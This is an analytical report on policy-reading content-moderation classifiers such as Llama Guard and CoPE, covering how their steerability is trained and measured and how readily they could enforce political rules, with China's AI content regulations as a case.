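# Bring-your-own-policy safety classifiers and how readily they enforce political content rules

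## What a policy-reading classifier does, and what counts as a political rule

A safety classifier is a model that sorts content into permitted and forbidden. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to screen users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, and social platforms use them to screen members' posts. The classifier only labels the content, and the operator decides whether to block it, pass it to a human reviewer or do nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes classifiers as a primary layer of defence for language models, added on top of the training that teaches a chatbot to respond safely.

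Social platforms automate moderation mainly because of volume. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that a platform earns very little on each post, so it can afford to spend very little on each decision. They add that frontline human reviewers are mostly not allowed to use discretion. Platforms write their content policies as black-and-white codes so that thousands of reviewers will reach the same answer, which means the policies are already close to instructions a machine could follow.

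### Two kinds of classifier

Most older classifiers are not given the policy document. Their developers label thousands of examples according to the policy and train a model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI explains, the model infers the policy's boundaries from what the forbidden examples have in common. Such a fixed-category classifier learns its harm categories in training, so a platform that changes its policy on reclaimed slurs, for example, has to relabel examples and retrain it.

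A policy-reading classifier takes a written policy as input each time it runs, along with the content to be classified. The policy usually contains definitions and exceptions, and sometimes worked examples. Developers also call the approach "bring your own policy", because whoever runs the model can edit the policy and enforce the new rule the same day. The distinction between these classifiers and those with pre-defined policies is a little blurry in practice. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared eleven moderation systems and listed six as having pre-defined policies and three as accepting a policy in the prompt. The other two, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, fell somewhere in between.

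OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model, which also needs more time and computing power. A trained classifier may well be the better choice for a rule that rarely changes and has plenty of labelled examples.

### The general form, and how to score it

A policy-reading classifier computes a function of two things:

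f(content, policy) → verdict

Some models also return a reason or the rule that the content broke. A fixed-category classifier computes g(content) → verdict, with one policy built into g during training.

The second input, the policy, makes steerability possible. Suppose two policies, p₁ and p₂, require different verdicts on a post x. A steerable classifier returns the correct verdict under each policy, so f(x, p₁) differs from f(x, p₂). Correctness matters because verdicts can also change for bad reasons. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite work by Palla and colleagues, who argue that general-purpose language models give inconsistent answers when only the wording of the prompt changes. The opposite fault is a built-in judgement, a tendency learned in training to flag or pass certain content regardless of the policy.

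Tests of these models often use the same four measures. Suppose a gardening forum bans politics, and 100 of its 1,000 posts this month are political. The classifier flags 120 posts, 80 of which are political.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.
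- The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier wrongly flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were political, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 44 others, so precision would drop to 15%. A score from a test set that is half violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on a forum where few posts break the rule.

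All four numbers also depend on an answer key, which somebody made by applying the policy. They measure how well the classifier agrees with the rule-writer's reading of the rule, so a classifier can score perfectly even when the rule is bad.

### One post under three rules

Consider the post "Join the march on Saturday against the new tax", and three policies an operator might supply:

(a) Do not incite violence.

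(b) This is a gardening forum. No politics.

(c) Do not promote assemblies that the authorities have not authorised.

Under (a) the post is fine, since it invites people to a march and mentions no violence. Under (b) it breaks the rule, because a protest against a tax is politics on any ordinary reading. Under (c) the answer depends on whether the authorities have authorised the march, which is not stated in the post. A model that sees only the post and the policy cannot look this up. The operator has to add it to the policy text, either as a list of authorised events or as a presumption that marches are unauthorised unless listed. If the policy includes this and the march is not on the list, the post breaks (c) too.

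At that point (b) and (c) require the same operation. The model reads a description of forbidden content, checks the post against it and returns "violates" if the post fits. It has no separate input for who wrote the policy or what will happen to the post's author.

Rules (b) and (c) are both political rules, meaning content rules that depend on political subject, viewpoint or activity, whoever writes them. Rule (b) depends on subject and rule (c) on activity. A rule against criticising the tax would depend on viewpoint, so it would not cover "Join the march *for* the new tax", although (b) and (c) would. Rule (a) is not political in this sense, but it will sometimes cover political posts.

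The forum and the state differ in who imposes the rule and with what force. A gardener whose post is removed can post it somewhere else. Rule (c) has a real counterpart in Russian law, with heavier consequences. In *Kablis v. Russia*, a 2019 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights available on the legal database BAILII, Kablis had posted on the social network VKontakte about a small picket planned for September 2015. The town administration had refused permission because of the location. A deputy Prosecutor General treated the post as campaigning for an unlawful public event, and the authorities had the account blocked. According to a summary from the European Audiovisual Observatory, the posts contained no call to violent, disorderly or otherwise unlawful acts, so they would have passed rule (a). Kablis had also written openly that the event lacked approval, so his text, unlike the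 march post, stated whether the event was approved.

A related judgment, *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), also on BAILII, describes the blocking procedure. Since an amendment of December 2013, the Prosecutor General has been able to identify websites that call for participation in unauthorised gatherings and send a blocking request directly to the telecoms regulator, without a court order. The regulator notifies the hosting provider, which blocks the page immediately. According to Lexploria, a legal research service, the prosecutor treated articles that merely approved of protests as calls to join them. The Court had already found this ground for blocking excessively broad. Anyone who gave rule (c) to a classifier would need to define "promote" to avoid the same problem.

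A Hong Kong court sentenced Chow Hang-tung to 15 months in prison in January 2022 for inciting others to take part in an unauthorised assembly, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Top Hong Kong court overturns Tiananmen activist Chow Hang-tung's acquittal* (2024). Police had banned the assembly, a vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, on Covid-19 grounds. She won her appeal that December, but the city's top court later overturned the acquittal.

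### What China requires of AI services

China has gone further than most states in writing political rules for AI output, and Alibaba and Ant Group, two of the developers whose classifiers this report discusses, work under those rules. The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that never reaches the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content including incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information.

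Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, which is a heavier responsibility than a platform has for hosting other people's posts. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the output, correct the model (for instance, by further training) and report to the authorities. Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms.

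A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 makes these duties testable. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. The first group, violations of socialist core values, begins with subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Later entries cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and unreliable medical information. At least 90% of a model's sampled raw output must be free of all 31 risks. Providers must also use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to detect forbidden user input. The standard's reference methods describe classifiers that cover the whole list, a library of at least 10,000 keywords refreshed weekly, and two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse every question in the first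 bank, which in effect checks for missed violations. It should refuse none in the second, which in effect checks for false positives and includes questions about China's political system and history.

"Safety" in a Chinese document often covers political material. The word in the standard's title, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. The drafters' English title uses "security", while the American translators chose "safety" in most places. Content security, the part of *anquan* that keeps politically forbidden material out of AI output, is on the same list as the risks a Western developer would recognise, and providers test for both together.

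The list is still too vague to use as a policy, since "undermining national unity and social stability" does not settle whether the march post is forbidden. The standard leaves that to providers, who are to write their own operating procedures and criteria for identifying each risk. A fixed-category classifier would satisfy the wording, because the standard defines a classification model as one that assigns inputs to categories. But a provider that has to write criteria anyway, and revise its test questions monthly, has an obvious use for a model that can read those criteria.

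The 2023 measures remain in use. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 new services that completed filing in January and February 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) cited the measures in September as part of the regulatory framework and reported that chatbots including Alibaba's Qwen had tightened their review of training and output content. The crackdown targeted fabricated news, impersonation, vulgar material and harm to minors, so it is stronger evidence that China actively enforces its AI rules than that it enforces the political ones.

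China's AI rules may soon change. The country has no comprehensive national AI law, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that the government intends to speed up work on one. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) describes a July draft that would move the generative-AI duties into a 94-article general internet regulation. The content requirement shows no sign of being relaxed. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports a late-November draft from the National Data Administration that would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or goes against mainstream values. Companies could reduce their liability by citing reasonable measures they had taken, which would give providers another reason to run a classifier.

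### Two meanings of "neutral"

People who call a policy-reading classifier neutral may mean that it has no judgements of its own. Chakrabarti and colleagues make roughly this claim when they say their model lets developers enforce diverse standards "without relying on predefined value judgments". In the terms used above, built-in judgement is zero, so the verdict depends only on the content and the policy. Testers can check this by holding the policy fixed and changing a detail that should not matter. Under the gardening forum's rule, a post about a march in Chengdu and a post about a march in Leeds are equally off-topic, so a neutral model flags both.

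Models may not start out this way. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of swap on ten chatbots from the United States, China and the open-weight community (open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and alter). They kept each request the same but changed its setting between China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. These models also refused requests to mobilise people more than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and pro-government. That pattern is closer to rule (c) than to a ban on criticism.

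The experiments cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, and refusing to help with a rally is a different task from labelling a post about one. Still, Liu and colleagues note that any restriction trained into a model's weights carries over to every copy and fine-tuned version. Developers commonly build classifiers by fine-tuning general models, so a classifier could inherit a leaning that nobody wrote into its policy.

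The other meaning of "neutral" is that the model works equally well for every rule-writer. The test is whether its accuracy, measured by F1, is the same on the forum's rule, the ministry's rule and a rule that protects the marchers from harassment. A model with a strong built-in judgement will usually fail this test as well, because it loses the most accuracy on rules that conflict with that judgement. But a model with no leanings can also fail. It may handle English better than Uyghur, or short rules better than long statutes, and then some rule-writers get a worse tool for reasons that have nothing to do with politics.

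The two meanings also matter to different people. A forum owner who wants the house rules applied as written needs the first, and doesn't need the model to work well for anyone else. The second matters to someone deciding whether to publish the model, because a classifier that works equally well for every rule-writer will enforce (c) as reliably as (b).

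## Llama Guard: replacing the list of forbidden categories

Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier for chatbot conversations, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues objected in *Llama Guard* (2023) that existing moderation tools each enforced one policy, which customers could not adapt. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, to judge conversations against a list of forbidden categories in its prompt. Meta published the weights, so anyone who ran the model could use a different list.

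Meta trained the model on only one list, so it may not follow a different one. The evidence on this model and its successors is mixed.

### The prompt template

A Llama Guard prompt has four parts. The first line tells the model whether to check the user's messages or the chatbot's. The list of categories comes next, then the conversation, and finally an instruction about the form of the answer.

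The original list has six categories, numbered O1 to O6: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, self-harm, and regulated substances. Each entry briefly describes what a speaker "should not" do and what a speaker "can" do. OctoAI's *Using Llama Guard to moderate text*, a tutorial from a company that hosted AI models, reprints the whole template. The entry on guns forbids help with firearm crimes but permits discussing the arguments for and against owning firearms, so the default list explicitly allows at least one political debate.

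The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories by number on the second. Because the verdict always comes first, the operator can use the probability of "unsafe" at that position as a score between 0 and 1 and choose a threshold for flagging.

Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is safe, but the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under category O3 (criminal planning).

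### Adapting the list without retraining

In zero-shot use, the operator writes new category names, with or without descriptions, and gives no examples. The gardening forum might write "O1: Politics" and add that members should not discuss parties or protests but may discuss the council's rules on allotments.

In few-shot use, the operator also puts two to four examples of each category in the prompt. Some break the rule, and others are hard negatives, which are permitted messages that closely resemble forbidden ones. The forum could use "Join the march on Saturday against the new tax" as a violation and "Join us on Saturday to clear the nettles" as a hard negative.

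Inan and colleagues tested both methods on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had published with labels from its own taxonomy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall over every threshold and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, not adapted | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, zero-shot with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
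| OpenAI's own moderation tool | 0.856 |
| Llama Guard, few-shot with descriptions and examples | 0.872 |

OpenAI had trained its tool on data similar to the test set, so this was a good result for Llama Guard in 2023. But it is weak evidence of steerability. Llama Guard scored 0.837 without OpenAI's categories, and adding them raised the score by only 0.010. Both taxonomies cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so a classifier that ignored the new list would still have done well.

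The scoring was also lenient, since it counted a flag as correct even if the model named the wrong category. Llama Guard did worse when the researchers scored each category separately, partly because it was not trained to separate hate from violence as OpenAI does. Adding examples to the prompt somewhat reduced the gap between the categories it handled well and those it handled badly.

The team also fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. With 20% of the training data, it performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. This is useful for an operator with labelled examples, but it still requires retraining the model.

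### Deleting a category

The simplest test of steerability is to delete a category and resubmit a message that it covered. Suppose message x falls under only one category, c, in list P. A steerable classifier should label x "unsafe" when given P and "safe" when given P without c. A classifier with a strong built-in judgement will flag x both times.

OctoAI published a trial of this kind, using a question about how to make crystal meth. With all six categories in the prompt, Llama Guard returned "unsafe" and the category O6 (regulated substances). OctoAI then deleted O6 from the prompt, and Llama Guard returned "safe". OctoAI presented this result as a demonstration of the model's flexibility.

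Between the two runs, OctoAI also relabelled the question as coming from the chatbot, but kept the template's instruction to check the user's messages. The second prompt therefore had no user message to check, which might be enough to explain the verdict.

The "safe" verdict is also debatable, because the list still contained criminal planning, which Inan and colleagues define as a catch-all for crimes that fit no other category. Once the drugs category is gone, making crystal meth arguably falls under criminal planning.

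Llama Guard can be expected to pass the test because Meta trained it to. For some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed every category that the message violated and changed the label to "safe". For others, they removed random categories that the message did not violate. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

This training teaches the model to drop categories from a familiar list. The gardening forum needs to add an unfamiliar category, and passing a deletion test is weak evidence that the model will enforce it.

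### A category called "Politics"

In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a discussion on the model-hosting website Hugging Face, the user celmore25 described testing the next version with unfamiliar categories. They replaced the list with "Politics" and "Competitors of JP Morgan", each with a one-sentence description. The model kept returning "safe" for a conversation that celmore25 thought was clearly a violation.

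This anecdote is about a single conversation on savings accounts, in which the last message asked about Goldman Sachs. Llama Guard 2 had missed a violation of the competitors rule, and the thread contains no test of the politics rule.

In reply to the complaint, Meta said it had used synthetic training data to make Llama Guard 2 more adaptable, and it reported better results on the taxonomies of existing moderation datasets. But it warned that generalisation could still be limited for categories "quite different from what is usually considered in content moderation".

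Meta also tried to fix the example. With the original prompt, the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.020. A fuller description, which named Goldman Sachs among the competitors, raised it to 0.148. Meta then added a note to the conversation stating outright that it engaged with a competitor, and the probability was still only 0.202.

Meta suggested fine-tuning on the new taxonomy or choosing a different threshold. With the fuller description, a threshold of 0.1 would have caught this message, but before using that threshold the operator would need to check how many permitted messages also score above it.

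I would expect a ban on politics to raise similar difficulties.

Most political posts, like the question about Goldman Sachs, are harmless by ordinary content moderation standards and violate only the operator's own rules.

### The MLCommons list and the elections category

Later versions switched to a standard list, a hazard taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists eleven categories for Llama Guard 2, none of them about elections. Llama Guard 3 adds defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters, which are tools that let a chatbot run programs. The code interpreter category is the only one that doesn't come from the MLCommons taxonomy.

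Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, explains the move on the grounds that classifiers are hard to compare without a common standard, because each follows its own policy and tends to do best on test data that matches it. On Meta's internal English test for the MLCommons list, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.939, against 0.805 for GPT-4 with the same taxonomy in its prompt. These scores cover only the list Llama Guard 3 was trained on, so they don't show how well it enforces other lists.

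Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, accepts images as well as text and keeps the fourteen categories. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the elections category covers "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including when, where and how to vote. A message with the wrong polling date breaks the rule, but an endorsement of a candidate or the march post does not.

The elections category is a political rule because its subject is political, but it forbids only false statements about procedure, not opinions. It is also hard to enforce from the text alone. Meta warns that the category may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems where errors about elections would matter a lot.

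Meta still invites operators to write their own categories. According to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4, they can customise the list for zero-shot or few-shot use and edit the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. The page gives no accuracy figures for customised lists. The software makes the list easy to change. A copy of Meta's card for a smaller model, project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 3 1B*, shows one setting for supplying new categories and another for excluding default ones.

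Meta's evaluation of Llama Guard 4 is more cautious. It leaves out competing models because, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, they typically do not match the policy that Llama Guard 4 was trained on. That mismatch would matter much less if these classifiers could follow any written policy equally well.

### Tests with other people's rules

Researchers disagree about whether and how to give Llama Guard an arbitrary rule. *DynaGuard* (2025) keeps Meta's fourteen categories and adds the new policy as a fifteenth, "Policy Violations". *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Llama Guard 3 as a fixed-category classifier, without giving it the rule.

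*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, put custom rules into the prompt and ran the deletion test on up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. Deleting the rule changed 1.4% of Llama Guard 3's verdicts, and swapping in a rule from a different area changed 1.5%. The model's accuracy was 51.1%, barely above chance, because it answered "compliant" almost every time.

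This was a harsh test. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the task and the model's training, and they cut each rule off at 300 characters, which may have removed the relevant part. Four general-purpose models also changed only 5% to 8% of their verdicts when the rule was removed, yet they were right about 90% of the time. They could probably infer most of the answers from the case descriptions alone.

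A deletion test is therefore most informative when the content breaks the rule but is otherwise harmless. The march post would be a good test item because a model with no rule against politics has little reason to flag it. If the verdict changed when the forum's rule was added, that would be good evidence that the model used the rule.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to images. It pairs each of 265 images with several policies, and nearly all the images are permitted under some and forbidden under others. A model earns credit on the "policy shift score" only when it judges an image correctly under both a policy that permits it and one that forbids it, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, with an overall accuracy of 51.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5.

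Some of that gap may come from the format, because Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to judge images together with a user's text, and its documentation rules out image-only classification. Even so, the result suggests that editing the policy may not reliably change the model's verdicts.

### Why the old list can persist

A likely explanation is that Meta's labellers applied one set of definitions. The model could learn to recognise each category as Meta defined it, then check whether that category was in the prompt. It could get the training examples right this way, including those with deleted categories, while making little use of the descriptions.

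The shortcut fails in two ways when an operator writes a new list. The model has not learned to recognise violations of an unfamiliar category, such as JP Morgan's competitors, and tends to let them through. It may also keep applying the old definition of a familiar category after the operator changes it. For example, if a platform rewrote "Hate" to permit reclaimed slurs, the model might still flag them.

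Some training methods do even less to discourage a model from ignoring the list of categories. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes removing categories that an example does not violate. Used alone, that method leaves every violating example labeled "unsafe", so a model could get the verdict right without using the list.

Song and colleagues found that different training can fix much of the problem, at least for images. They trained a model on pairs of prompts with the same image but policies that required opposite verdicts. Its policy shift score was 72.1, compared with 4.8 for the general-purpose model they started from. When they removed the part of the training objective that compared the two prompts in a pair, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even though the model still trained on the extra examples.

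## CoPE: training on policies that contradict each other

Song and colleagues got an image classifier to follow its policy by training it on pairs of prompts that required opposite verdicts. Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner's company, Zentropi, had already used a similar idea to train a text classifier, CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator). CoPE takes a written policy and a piece of text and outputs a single token, which is 1 if the text fits the policy's description of a violation and 0 if it doesn't.

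The first version, CoPE-A, is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with nine billion parameters. Chakrabarti and colleagues published the training method in December 2025. They wanted a model that had to use the policy text to predict the label.

### Contradictory example training

Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content, and the correct label for that content under that policy. The same content appears many times with different policies and conflicting labels.

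If a post is labelled 1 under one policy and 0 under another, a model that ignores the policy gets only one right. Training rewards correct labels, so it pushes the model towards using the policy.

To produce these conflicts, the team started with a moderately strict seed policy for each subject, such as hate speech. Moderate policies tend to have many inclusions and many exceptions, which leaves plenty to edit in either direction. The team then wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict. They loosened a policy by cutting or narrowing its list of violations and adding exceptions, and tightened it by doing the reverse. They also phrased each variant differently, even where it covered the same content as another.

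In some subjects, the team then made three to five small definitional changes to each of the five policies, such as deleting two protected groups from a hate speech policy and keeping a third. This time they left the rest of the wording alone, so two almost identical policies could require different labels. A subject that went through both stages ended up with roughly 15 to 25 policies, and the team labelled the same content under every one. The whole training set had about 60,000 labels, according to the model card, Zentropi's *CoPE-A* (2024).

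In a small made-up example, the seed policy protects nationalities and occupations, and forbids calling any of these groups subhuman. The permissive variant forbids only calls for violence against them. The strict variant also forbids unflattering generalisations about them. The last two policies are copies of the seed, each with one kind of group deleted.

| Post | Permissive | Seed | Strict | Seed without nationalities | Seed without occupations |
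|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Belgians are vermin" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Accountants are vermin" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Accountants are dull" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Belgians are vermin" violates the seed policy but is allowed once nationalities are removed from the list. A model that ignored the policy would give each post the same label under every policy, so it could get at most 10 out of 15 right.

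The model could do better by estimating how nasty each post is and how strict each policy seems, then flagging the post if it is nastier than the policy allows. This shortcut would get the first three columns right without checking who is protected. If the model treated the last two policies like the seed, it would score 13 out of 15. It could never score 15 with this shortcut, because it would have to rank the Belgians post as nastier than "Accountants are vermin" for one of those policies and less nasty for the other.

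The small definitional changes therefore probably do the most to make the model use the definitions, but the team made them in only some subjects. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that their training data makes it "impossible" to succeed through memorised patterns or cultural heuristics. That claim seems too strong for the subjects where only the strictness varied.

They also expect the model to handle any policy that falls between the extremes it trained on. If it has learned one hate speech policy that bans microaggressions and another that bans only violent threats against a few groups, it should be able to apply anything in between. This is plausible for new policies on a familiar subject, but it gives no particular reason to expect good results on a subject that was missing from training.

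The method needs every policy to give a clear answer, but whether the answers are wise or practical is, the authors write, "immaterial to the training process". Removing nationality from a hate speech policy makes a useful training example partly because most platforms would never do it, so the model can't get the label right by guessing what a sensible moderator would do. Because the training disregards whether a policy is good, the authors warn that authoritarian governments could misuse such models, and they propose a restrictive licence.

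### Binocular labelling

Contradictory labels teach the model to use the policy only if the policy determines the labels. People applying a vague rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" have to fall back on a general sense of what is offensive, and the model can learn that sense instead of the rule. CoPE's training policies must therefore be deterministic, meaning that readers who independently apply the same policy to the same posts should agree with an F1 of at least 0.9.

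F1 can measure agreement between two readers if one reader's labels serve as the answer key for the other's. Suppose the first reader flags A posts, the second flags B, and C posts are flagged by both. With the second reader's labels as the key, precision is C/A and recall is C/B. Using the first reader's labels instead swaps precision and recall, so F1 is 2C/(A + B) either way. If two readers of 1,000 posts flag 200 and 210, with 190 in common, F1 is 380/410, or about 0.93.

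Having people label everything several times would be slow. Chakrabarti and colleagues instead used a procedure they call binocular labelling, which compares two wordings of one policy:

1. A person drafts the policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rewrites it with as much new wording as possible and the same meaning. A person lightly corrects the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under each version.
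4. People review only the posts on which the two sets of labels differ, and choose the label that better fits the original policy.
5. The team revises the original to remove the ambiguities it has found, and repeats the process until F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.

In the example with 1,000 posts, the reviewers would have to look at only 30. After the last round, the team corrected the remaining discrepancies by hand to produce the final labels.

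The procedure works because when paraphrases of a policy produce different results, the policy often has a gap. Suppose the gardening forum bans "political posts", and the paraphrase bans "posts about public affairs". The tool might pass a complaint about the council's hosepipe ban under the first wording and flag it under the second. The forum's owner would then know to add a line about water restrictions.

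The requirement concerns agreement among people, but the procedure mostly measures whether GPT-4 agrees with itself. If GPT-4 misapplies both wordings in the same way, the labels match and nobody reviews the post. The final manual check would not reliably catch such errors either, because it also concentrated on discrepancies. GPT-4's built-in judgements could therefore enter CoPE's training labels, even though the contradictory examples are meant to keep such judgements out.

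### Results against the models of 2024

For testing, the team held a random set of posts and a random set of policy variants out of training, but CoPE-A had trained on other policies about the same subjects. This table gives the F1 scores. ShieldGemma is Google's fixed-category classifier, and a dash means the team gave no score because the subject was outside a classifier's categories.

| Test set | CoPE-A | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
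|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, external) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

On hate speech, CoPE-A scored higher than GPT-4o because it caught more of the violations (93% compared with 78%). GPT-4o's flags were more often correct (97% compared with 89%), so forum operators who particularly want to avoid removing permitted posts might have preferred GPT-4o.

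GPT-4o and CoPE-A differ even more in the kinds of errors they make on harassment. All of GPT-4o's flags were right, but it caught only 17% of the violations. CoPE-A caught 78%, but almost a third of its flags were wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether CoPE-A's low score is due to inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject.

All the test sets in the table except Ethos are internal. CoPE-A had an advantage on the internal sets because it had trained on thousands of labels showing how this team interprets its own policies. On Ethos, a hate speech benchmark from outside researchers, that advantage is smaller, and CoPE-A only tied with GPT-4o. The CoPE paper still presents the result as a sign of strong generalisation to unseen policies. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma came within two points, so a classifier with a fixed, built-in definition of hate speech could do nearly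 as well. Meta's early test with OpenAI's categories had the same weakness.

Despite its origins, the internal hate speech set is better evidence that CoPE-A uses the policy. Its correct labels vary with the policy, which should hurt a fixed-category classifier, and Llama Guard 3 scored 17 points lower. It is harder to tell how much the contradictory examples helped, because these tables compare CoPE-A with other models and not with a version trained without those examples.

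### A newer comparison

GPT-4o is an old baseline, even for a paper from December 2025. The same scores already appear in *CoPE-A*, which Zentropi last updated in December 2024.

A more useful comparison is in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for a successor released in May 2026. CoPE-B is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4, with 25.2 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.8 billion at a time. The test covers all seven of Zentropi's subjects, again with policies that were not in the training data. These are F1 scores for some of the models, with the average taken over all seven subjects:

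| Model | Average | Hate speech | Harassment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| CoPE-A | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4, without Zentropi's training | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

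CoPE-A beat GPT-4o on hate speech and harassment, but GPT-5.4 beats CoPE-A by ten points on hate speech and narrowly on harassment. CoPE-A still leads on toxicity and on sexual content, where it scored 0.95 against 0.88. CoPE-A's hate speech score fell from 91% to 81%, although the model had not changed. Zentropi had relabelled the test set, which may explain at least part of the drop. Differences of two or three points between models on such a test don't mean much.

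CoPE-B's overall lead over GPT-5.4 comes from large gaps on toxicity and violence. Without toxicity, both would average 0.81. On violence, CoPE-B scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.66.

On toxicity, GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 also had high recall and low precision. Chakrabarti and colleagues define toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation, so a model that flagged rudeness in general would produce this pattern. Willner's explanation, in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026), is that even the most advanced general-purpose models tend to classify in line with their own safety training, whereas Zentropi trained CoPE to apply the policy without strong priors.

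The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with CoPE having learned Zentropi's particular idea of toxicity from other policies on the subject. Testing CoPE against an independent team's labels, based on a definition of toxicity that Zentropi had never used, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

CoPE-B started from Gemma 4, so the Gemma 4 row gives some idea of what Zentropi's training adds. The average rose by five points. Toxicity improved most, by 15 points, but drugs fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and sexual content from 0.87 to 0.81. So even without this training, a recent general-purpose model can apply these policies fairly well.

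CoPE's speed and modest hardware needs are a stronger argument for it than its accuracy. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open tools for online safety, tested CoPE-B and found that it answered in well under a second on ordinary graphics hardware, even with a long policy. CoPE-B produces its verdict in one step, while a reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens first. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, a version that also accepts images, averaged 0.82 on the same text test but has no published scores for images.

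None of these scores measures steerability directly. They average over many policies and posts, so they don't show how often a model gets the same post right under two policies that disagree about it. Zentropi describes steerability as CoPE-B's main improvement over CoPE-A and promised a separate benchmark for it. ROOST noted the lack of reliable benchmarks for safety models and said that user-written policies make comparison even harder. A text version of Song and colleagues' policy shift score would be a good start.

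### Subjects and rules outside the tests

CoPE's seven subjects are hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, all conventional harms that most large platforms already moderate. The held-out policies test whether CoPE can apply a new definition of a subject it was trained on, such as harassment, but not whether it can apply a definition of politics, which none of its training policies covered.

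The evidence on other subjects is only anecdotal. In about an hour, Willner used Zentropi's system to build a classifier for requests to undress real people in photographs. It did well on examples from the social network X, but Willner had not tried it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has put CoPE-B on its servers for evaluation (*Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*). In a trial request, the model correctly flagged "CLICK HERE TO WIN $10000!!!" under a one-sentence rule against spam. Spam is not among the seven subjects, but almost any spam filter would have caught that message, so the trial barely tests whether the rule mattered.

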